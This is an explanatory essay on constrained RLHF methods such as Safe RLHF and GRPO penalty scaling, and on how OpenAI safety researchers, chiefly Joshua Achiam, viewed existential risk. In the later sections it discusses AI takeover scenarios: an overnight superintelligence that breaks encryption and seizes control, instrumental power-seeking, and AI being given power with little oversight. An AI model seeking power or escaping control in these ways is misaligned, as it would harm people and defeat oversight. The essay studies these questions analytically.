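Researchers combined preference learning with constraints in language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot using one network to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which is close to what Ray and colleagues had proposed. Dai's team was at Peking University and released its code through PKU-Alignment, the group that also developed Safety-Gymnasium. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) cites Ray and colleagues' work at OpenAI for the Lagrangian version of PPO that Dai's team used.

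A chatbot can avoid harm by refusing to answer, but then it is useless. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed, well-organised reply is more helpful in the narrow sense, while a refusal is less harmful. A contractor who has to choose the better reply overall must weigh helpfulness against harm every time.

Contractors ranked each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model.

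The cost model needed something extra. Comparisons determine only the difference between two scores, so a limit on the scores would mean nothing. Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to fix the zero point. If answer a is more harmful than answer b, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(C(a) − C(b)) − ln σ(s_a C(a)) − ln σ(s_b C(b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and s is +1 for an answer that contractors marked harmful and −1 for one they marked safe. Suppose a is harmful and b is safe. Costs of 2 and −1 give a loss of 0.49. Costs of 5 and 2 have the same difference, but the loss is 2.18, because the safe answer is now on the wrong side of zero.

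Ideally every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Standard RL cannot guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead and used the Lagrangian method to adjust the penalty. The choice to limit the average matters more here than in Safety Gym, where the lowest cost was 0, because a very safe answer has a negative cost that can cancel out the positive cost of a harmful one. For example, nine answers at −1 and one at +8 average −0.1, which would satisfy a limit of zero.

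The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, and trained it in three rounds. From the second round, they also attacked the model to find questions that still produced harmful answers, and added these to the training. The share of harmful answers on the test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness, which under the usual chess formula means winning about 89% of comparisons.

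Most of that improvement could have come from three rounds of new data, so it does not show that constraints beat a single reward. Dai and colleagues tested this more directly in two experiments using the first round.

In one experiment, contractors gave a single overall preference for each pair. They agreed with one another 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged these separately. The model trained on overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This supports the conjecture that separate requirements are easier to learn, partly because people judge them more consistently.

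*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of such judgements, gives another reason to separate them. The dataset's helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with whether people had marked an answer as safe, so a developer would learn very little about harm from a reward model for helpfulness.

The other test kept both models but replaced the adjustable penalty with a fixed one, as in the factory example. Dai and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness, and values of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness. Values of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

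That fits the argument for limits, but once the Lagrangian penalty settles down, it behaves like a fixed penalty of the same size. Its advantage must come from changing during training or from reaching a value that the researchers had not tried. A developer with enough computing power to try more fixed penalties might close some of the gap, though setting a limit would still avoid that search.

There is less support for the idea that prohibitions are especially easy to learn. On data from all three rounds, the cost model ranked pairs correctly 70.44% of the time and the reward model 73.95%. The cost model's accuracy in telling safe answers from harmful ones fell from 95.62% in the first round to about 85% in the next two, after the researchers had added questions designed to provoke harmful answers. A chatbot can stay within its limit as measured by such a model and still give harmful answers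 that the model mistakes for safe ones.

### Constrained language models since 2024

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) calls the Lagrangian method a standard way to solve constrained RLHF problems. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that take images as well as text.

Several later methods are meant to fix the weakness of limiting only the average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of them. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model is writing its answer.

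Fixed penalties have not disappeared. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses one in a variant of Safe RLHF. In principle, a fixed penalty can enforce a limit if it applies only to the cost above that limit. The factory robot would then maximise

100v − ν × max(0, v² − 1)

Any penalty above 50 gives a speed of exactly 1, and a penalty of 1,000 would still do so after the factory widened its doors. The designer therefore only has to choose a large enough penalty, rather than find the exact one. This weakens the 2019 case against fixed penalties, but the case for stating a limit still holds because the formula includes a limit.

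Most developers seem to do something simpler, which is to set the weights by hand and keep them fixed throughout training. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this common practice. It also identifies a problem with adjustable penalties in GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that scores each answer relative to others in a group. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.

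If a developer combines reward and cost before this step, a higher penalty also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Suppose reward and cost are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. With a penalty of 1, both have a weight of 0.71. Tripling the penalty mostly reduces the weight of the reward, which falls to 0.32, while the weight of the cost rises only to 0.95.

*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids this by rescaling reward and cost separately before combining them. It uses this method to train models that control robots from images and instructions, inside a learned simulation. It repeats the 2019 argument that results under a fixed penalty depend too much on a hand-picked number. The simulation also helps with safe exploration, because a robot can make its mistakes there. Safe exploration had mattered little for chatbots, since a harmful answer during training reaches only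 the software and the people who grade it.

Researchers now also reuse learned costs. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the reward and cost models from the Peking University project to train Pythia-70m, a language model about a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B. Like the Blocker in Pong, the cost model is used with a new learner but for the same task, in this case judging answers to questions. To test the conjecture about widgets and doodads, someone would have to learn a cost in one kind of work and see whether it still prevents harm in another.

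## 2017 to 2026: What the researchers said about existential risk

Readers can't tell from the papers alone why the members of the Safe Exploration team chose to work on safety. An engineer who never worried about human extinction could agree with everything Ray and colleagues wrote about constraints, and might write the same paper as someone who feared extinction and saw constraints as one way to prevent it.

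Some researchers may have joined OpenAI because they were already worried about existential risk. Others may have joined for other reasons and begun to worry about it there. Still others may have worked on safety for different reasons throughout, such as wanting robots not to injure people.

| What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The researcher adopted the concern after joining | Doubt or indifference in writing from before they joined, and concern in later statements |
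| The researcher joined because of the concern | A blog post, email or application from before they joined that gives the risk as a reason |
| The researcher worked on safety for other reasons | Other reasons given at the time, and little interest in existential risk before or after |

The date of each statement matters because people often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Someone who explains in 2026 why they joined OpenAI in 2017 knows how AI has developed since, and may own valuable shares in the company. A researcher's silence about existential risk is also weak evidence of their views, since most doctoral students never publish an opinion on human extinction.

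### The Charter of 2018

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported that the Charter committed the company to working towards AGI, defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In the "Long-term safety" section of its Charter, OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to use it. It worried that the last stage of development might become a race that left no time for precautions. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years, according to the copy of the Charter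 kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

This Charter applied to the whole company, so working under it does not show that someone feared an existential catastrophe. In 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees in three areas, and safety was only one of them. People whose job was to make AI systems more capable worked under the same clauses as the Safe Exploration team.

The Charter also can't explain why Achiam joined, because he had been a full-time employee since December 2017, before it was published. OpenAI's mission at that time, which Fortune (2026) quotes from the company's filings, was partly to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to spread the benefits widely. That mission could appeal equally to someone worried about extinction and to someone worried about factory robots.

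The April 2026 version of OpenAI's principles leaves out the promise to stop competing, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Neither the 2018 promise nor its removal is good evidence that employees' concerns about a race had changed at the time.

Even a job in safety is weaker evidence than it used to be that someone worries about existential risk. In mid-2017 the safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano. In May 2026 Jeremy Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people worked on safety there, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Some of them monitor how customers use the company's models, which is useful whether or not AI could ever threaten humanity.

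### Achiam's first months at OpenAI

Achiam was 25 when he came to OpenAI as an intern, in September 2017 according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. The main example in his paper on CPO had been a robot arm that might hurt nearby workers.

A roboticist with no interest in AGI would naturally choose that example. But Amodei listed safe exploration because he was looking for problems with both a short-term and a long-term version, and a student who worried about AGI could have picked it for the same reason. Knowing whether Achiam was worried about AGI when he chose the topic would require something he wrote about it before September 2017.

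The earliest dated event relevant to Achiam's views is a staff meeting in February 2018, when Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was leaving its board. Achiam testified about the meeting on 13 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

### The meeting with Musk

Almost all of OpenAI's 50 or 60 employees attended. By Achiam's account, Musk told them that his car company, Tesla, would speed up its AI work and recruit the same engineers as OpenAI. He was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to move faster. Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race to build AGI.

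Achiam joined in and told Musk that such a race was an "unsafe proposition". He thought it would be reckless to build AGI without first making sure it was safe, because so much about it was unknown. Musk became defensive and called him a jackass. At the next staff meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden donkey and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety." Amodei and David Luan were two of the colleagues behind the trophy, according to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026).

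In court testimony quoted by KTVU, Achiam also described what had worried him and his colleagues. He said they did not know which technical path would lead to AGI, or whether a "super-intelligence bootstrapping event" was science fiction. He meant a system that someone leaves running overnight and that by morning is intelligent enough to break encryption and take over the world.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had testified about the same meeting a week earlier. He recalled Musk telling the staff that catching up was the most important thing and that he would not work on safety. As Brockman remembered it, Musk saw no point in sheep "dictating safety" if the wolves were not doing the same.

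Musk argued that if a careless laboratory builds AGI first, the precautions of its slower rivals may protect nobody. Achiam replied, in effect, that a careful laboratory in a hurry stops being careful. Both assumed that AGI could be very dangerous, but they disagreed about whether building it quickly makes the danger smaller or larger.

Musk's account differs. When his lawyer asked whether he had ever called an OpenAI employee a jackass, he said it was possible, according to The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026). He added that he doesn't lose his temper or yell, but that strong language is sometimes needed to get people "out of their comfort zone". Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, reports that Musk denied it more firmly, saying he might have told someone in a friendly way not to be a jackass but had not called anyone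 one. Achiam told the jury that the remark "was not friendly". Musk also gave another reason for leaving the board, which was to concentrate on Tesla and SpaceX.

Achiam was not a neutral witness. Under cross-examination, he agreed that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million, though KTVU reported the figure as more than $50 million. He also praised the company's leaders and its commitment to safety. OpenAI's lawyers wanted to undermine Musk's reputation as a defender of AI safety, and two weeks before Achiam testified, one of them had challenged Musk's image of himself as "the paladin of safety and regulation", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

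On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding and dismissed his claims. The verdict therefore does not help to decide between the two accounts. The judge had also declined to admit the trophy as evidence.

Still, Achiam very probably did object to a race for AGI in February 2018, about five months after he arrived. Musk conceded that he might have used the word, Brockman remembered him dismissing safety work, and OpenAI's lawyers had the trophy to show in court. This makes it hard to maintain that Achiam cared only about robots. But he could have picked up the concern from Amodei, Christiano or other colleagues in those five months, and he could equally have brought it with him from Berkeley. He was also describing the overnight takeover from memory, eight years later.

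### "One of the x-risk people"

His public posts are better evidence of his views because they are dated and he didn't write them for a trial. On 14 March 2021, the year he finished his doctorate, he wrote, "I consider myself one of the x-risk people", using the short form of "existential risk". He added that most of the others would reject his ideas on how to prevent it.

He proposed adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions. Developers should look for hazards, decide which are most serious, and write up the analysis so that others can follow it. If they did this, he thought, "we'll get there". He said that people worried about existential risk had rejected such practices, and called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made.

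In his thesis, Achiam makes a similar complaint about AI safety researchers who ignore systems safety. In the post, he adds that he thought the future of humanity was at stake. So he combined the engineering view with a concern about existential risk, and he thought hazard analysis was how to reduce that risk.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, collected this post and many later ones. Several of them state Achiam's general position:

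| Date | What Achiam wrote |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2022 | It is plausible that AGI leads to existential risk, but the timelines and probabilities people claim are "way, way out of connection to reality" |
| 25 April 2023 | Existential risk is "real, even if unlikely", and AGI makes various kinds of it more likely |
| 7 June 2023 | People should discuss how likely each scenario is, because nobody knows what will happen |
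| 23 March 2024 | "Total doomerism is baseless", but unconcerned optimism is "jarring and indefensible" |

In the April 2023 post, he also called a "hard take off" extremely unlikely and largely ruled out on physical grounds. In a hard take off, AI would go from roughly human abilities to vastly greater ones in a very short time, much like the overnight takeover he described in court. He said that he and his colleagues had not known in 2018 whether such a scenario was science fiction. If he remembered correctly, working at OpenAI made him less worried about a hard take off.

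### One in a million

In an undated clarification of an earlier remark, Achiam called the probability of everyone being dead within ten years "extremely small (1e-6)", or one in a million. He said only that the probability within 100 years was much less than 100%.

He thought AGI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without intending to. For example, people might ask a helpful and aligned AGI to solve a scientific problem, then use the solution to build a superweapon that destroys them. He also found it moderately plausible that humanity would be gradually transformed into something else, and thought most discussions neglected this. But he wrote that anyone who put the chance of AGI "immediately and intentionally" killing everyone at 5% to 10% or more was "absolutely not thinking clearly".

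The one-in-a-million figure covers only literal extinction within about a decade, which Mowshowitz takes to mean by 2032. It leaves out a world where people are still alive by then but headed for disaster. "Much less than 100%" over a century could mean 1% or 40%, so it is hard to tell how worried Achiam was about the longer term.

Mowshowitz accepts that the figure is narrower than it had seemed, but still finds it alarming. He doesn't see how anyone could be that sure their picture of the situation is right. Suppose someone is 99% sure of a theory under which the risk is one in a million, and thinks the risk would be 1% if the theory is wrong. Their overall estimate should then be

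0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Almost all of that comes from the chance that the theory is wrong. To keep the overall estimate down to two in a million, they would have to be 99.99% sure of the theory. Achiam may have meant the number only as a way of saying "tiny", but a tiny estimate needs this kind of confidence.

### Doubts about power-seeking

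Achiam also questioned instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals all have reasons to seek resources. In March 2023 Achiam pointed out that any goal of the form "cause X" has more detailed versions of the form "cause X by means of these actions".

Bostrom's paperclip system has a reason to seize factories, but a system whose goal is to make paperclips by running one particular machine for a week does not, because seizing factories is not one of the steps. If nearly all possible goals were harmless in this way, a slightly wrong goal would almost certainly be harmless too. Achiam said that nobody knows whether they are, and that people worried about existential risk treat the opposite as if it needed no proof.

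Mowshowitz replies that it seems absurd to think almost none of the goals people might plausibly give an AI would lead to unwanted subgoals. Most people spend much of their lives doing things only for the sake of something else. He also interprets reports on existing models as showing that they already pursue such subgoals.

Achiam was right to ask for evidence, but counting possible goals is a poor way to estimate the risk, because the goals agents learn in training aren't a random sample of them. Developers want agents that can work out for themselves how to reach a result, which an agent can't do if its goal fixes every step. His argument is more useful as design advice. A developer who restricts the means an agent may use, for example with a cost limit, removes some of the agent's reasons to seek power.

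A month later, Achiam argued that much of the debate was about the wrong danger. People were trying to stop AI from taking power by stealth or force, but in his view "it won't have to take what it is given freely", because companies want AI to handle more and more complicated decisions with little or no human oversight. He thought any safety strategy that depends on AI never getting power or resources was "dead on arrival".

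He proposed making AI behave reliably in each kind of decision it would face. This meant working out, for example, how it could make financial decisions without risking a massive loss, how much it should be allowed to spend on its own computing and retraining, and how developers could keep it from favouring one side in politics. In every field, somebody would have to build datasets and "appropriate safety constraints on outcomes", and turn these into training objectives. He considered general questions, such as how to detect power-seeking, useless by comparison.

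This plan applies the Safe Exploration team's programme to far more powerful systems, and it has the same weakness as a hand-written cost function. A list of dangerous outcomes in finance may be incomplete, and an agent that moves between finance, software and politics needs a list for each. Mowshowitz agrees that people will hand power to AI but thinks this plan would be very hard to carry out.

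In August 2023 Achiam wrote that *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system, was the only film about AI that had got the future right. He saw the film as a story in which fairly ordinary alignment methods work well enough to avoid doom, but the AI systems eventually want to go their own way.

Achiam was often harsh about people who expected worse outcomes than he did. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to stop dangerous AI training, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres that broke it. Achiam described this as a direct call for violence and denied that Yudkowsky was a founder of alignment research. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that people who want a law or treaty enforced are not advocating murder. Achiam counted himself among the people concerned about existential risk, but he rejected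 both the forecasts and the proposals of Yudkowsky, one of the best-known members of that group.

### A misreading and a correction

One of these posts could easily give the wrong impression if read alone. In the autumn of 2024, Mowshowitz took some of Achiam's old comments as a lecture telling effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI, that the risk from misaligned AGI was not real. He also wrongly called Achiam OpenAI's head of alignment.

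A week later, Mowshowitz apologised for trying to contact Achiam in a way that didn't reach him and for not looking for other statements that would have given context. In his longer analysis, which Achiam checked in draft for major errors, Mowshowitz concludes that Achiam clearly believes the risk is real and has worked to reduce it.

The remaining disagreement was mostly about how much ordinary safety practice can do. Mowshowitz thinks it is necessary and would be a great improvement on what some AI companies do, but he doubts that it would be enough, except perhaps by showing developers that they need to stop. He also criticises Achiam's habit of judging scenarios one at a time. He argues that anyone who adds up the disasters they can think of, and counts everything else as a good outcome, will underestimate the risk if good outcomes are hard to achieve.

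Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, at least for systems much more capable than any their makers have seen before. Hazard analysis works best when engineers know roughly how a machine fails, and Achiam and his co-authors did not know this about Codex until they tested it. That is a good reason to repeat the analysis for every new model, but it gives little reason to expect the analysis to find every serious hazard in time.

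In an August 2022 post, Achiam wrote that there was "no clear distinction" yet between work on alignment and work on capabilities, and in March 2024 he wrote that this was still true. If he was right, the projects researchers chose are a poor guide to what they were worried about.

### From safety researcher to chief futurist

On 25 September 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Achiam would lead a new "mission alignment" team. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite its name, the team did not work on making AI systems do what people intend. It explained the mission to employees and the public and helped keep the company's internal work consistent with it, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*.

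OpenAI broke up the team in February 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became chief futurist. He told the court in May that the job involved thinking about the side effects of AI on society, the economy and security. He described making sure AGI benefits everyone as "one of the highest and noblest callings we could possibly have", according to techyes.pages.dev.

In July 2026 he announced that he would leave at the end of the month, after almost nine years. He said he had no specific reason for leaving and had thought about it for a long time, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职* (Lü, 2026). He believed he could pursue the same mission outside a leading laboratory because the whole world now knew the "secret" of how far AI could go. He still expected that humanity could reach a peaceful future of unprecedented prosperity, and ended his message with a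 tribute to AGI safety.

Lü presents the resignation as part of a split at OpenAI between commerce and safety, and describes the futurist job as a nominal post with no power to review new products before release. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists him among people who left the company's safety and alignment teams, along with Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams.

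Achiam did not say he was leaving in protest, though the timing is suggestive. Two months earlier, he had praised OpenAI's commitment to safety while under oath. He may have been tactful both times, given his shares and his friends at the company. Without a statement from him, his departure is not evidence that he had become more worried about existential risk.

### The other safe-exploration researchers

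Achiam is easier to study than his colleagues because he posted so much. The work of Alex Ray, Adam Stooke, Christy Dennison and Ethan Knight is compatible with all three possibilities. Ray, for example, worked on encryption for satellites, then a robot hand, then Safety Gym and later InstructGPT. Someone who feared AGI and followed the most capable systems could have had that career, but so could an engineer who liked making new technology work properly.

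Achiam said that "a few of us" thought racing towards AGI was unsafe, and other safety staff questioned Musk at the 2018 meeting before Achiam did. So by then, Amodei and Christiano were not the only ones concerned about AGI. But the court reports don't identify these colleagues, so we can't tell whether any of them were on the Safe Exploration team.

David Held and Aviv Tamar, Achiam's co-authors on CPO, listed only Berkeley as their affiliation, so the paper gives no reason to ask what views they adopted at OpenAI. Abbeel did work at OpenAI, but OpenAI hired him to make agents more capable.

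The views of John Schulman, who helped invent TRPO, are harder to judge because he also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei had wanted that paper to suit people who did not share his expectations about AGI, so Schulman's co-authorship shows only that he thought the problems were worth studying.

### Amodei and Christiano

The evidence is clearer for the two men who started OpenAI's safety team. Both came from outside safe exploration research and were interested in the long-term risks of AI before or around the time they joined.

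The case for having joined out of concern about existential risk is strongest for Christiano, who had already written a lot about AI safety when he arrived. That writing is evidence of what he cared about, not a statement of why he took the job. His team also cited long-term concerns in its 2020 work on summaries, which is further evidence of his concern.

Amodei's interest in safety began with an engineering problem, unreliable speech recognisers, but by 2017 he also took seriously the "tail risk" that AGI might destroy humanity.

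Achiam wrote something quite similar in the 2020s. Both men believed the risk was real but that catastrophe was not the default, and both preferred problems that researchers could test on existing systems. They differed more over method. Amodei had put much of his effort into learning goals from people, while Achiam wanted to borrow from other kinds of engineering. Amodei's part in the trophy also suggests he shared Achiam's objection to a race, or at least admired him for making it.

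Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and Christiano in 2021. Amodei now heads Anthropic, which was founded by seven former OpenAI leaders and has become one of OpenAI's main rivals. Axios reported in 2026 that Christiano had returned to OpenAI as a board member.

Running a leading AI company, as Amodei does, is compatible with a strong fear of existential risk, and also with wanting to win. A critic could say that Amodei has joined the race he once gave Achiam a trophy for opposing. But someone who believes that AGI is coming anyway, and that careless people might build it first, can decide to compete for the sake of safety. Musk made a version of that argument in 2018 but did not persuade the safety staff.
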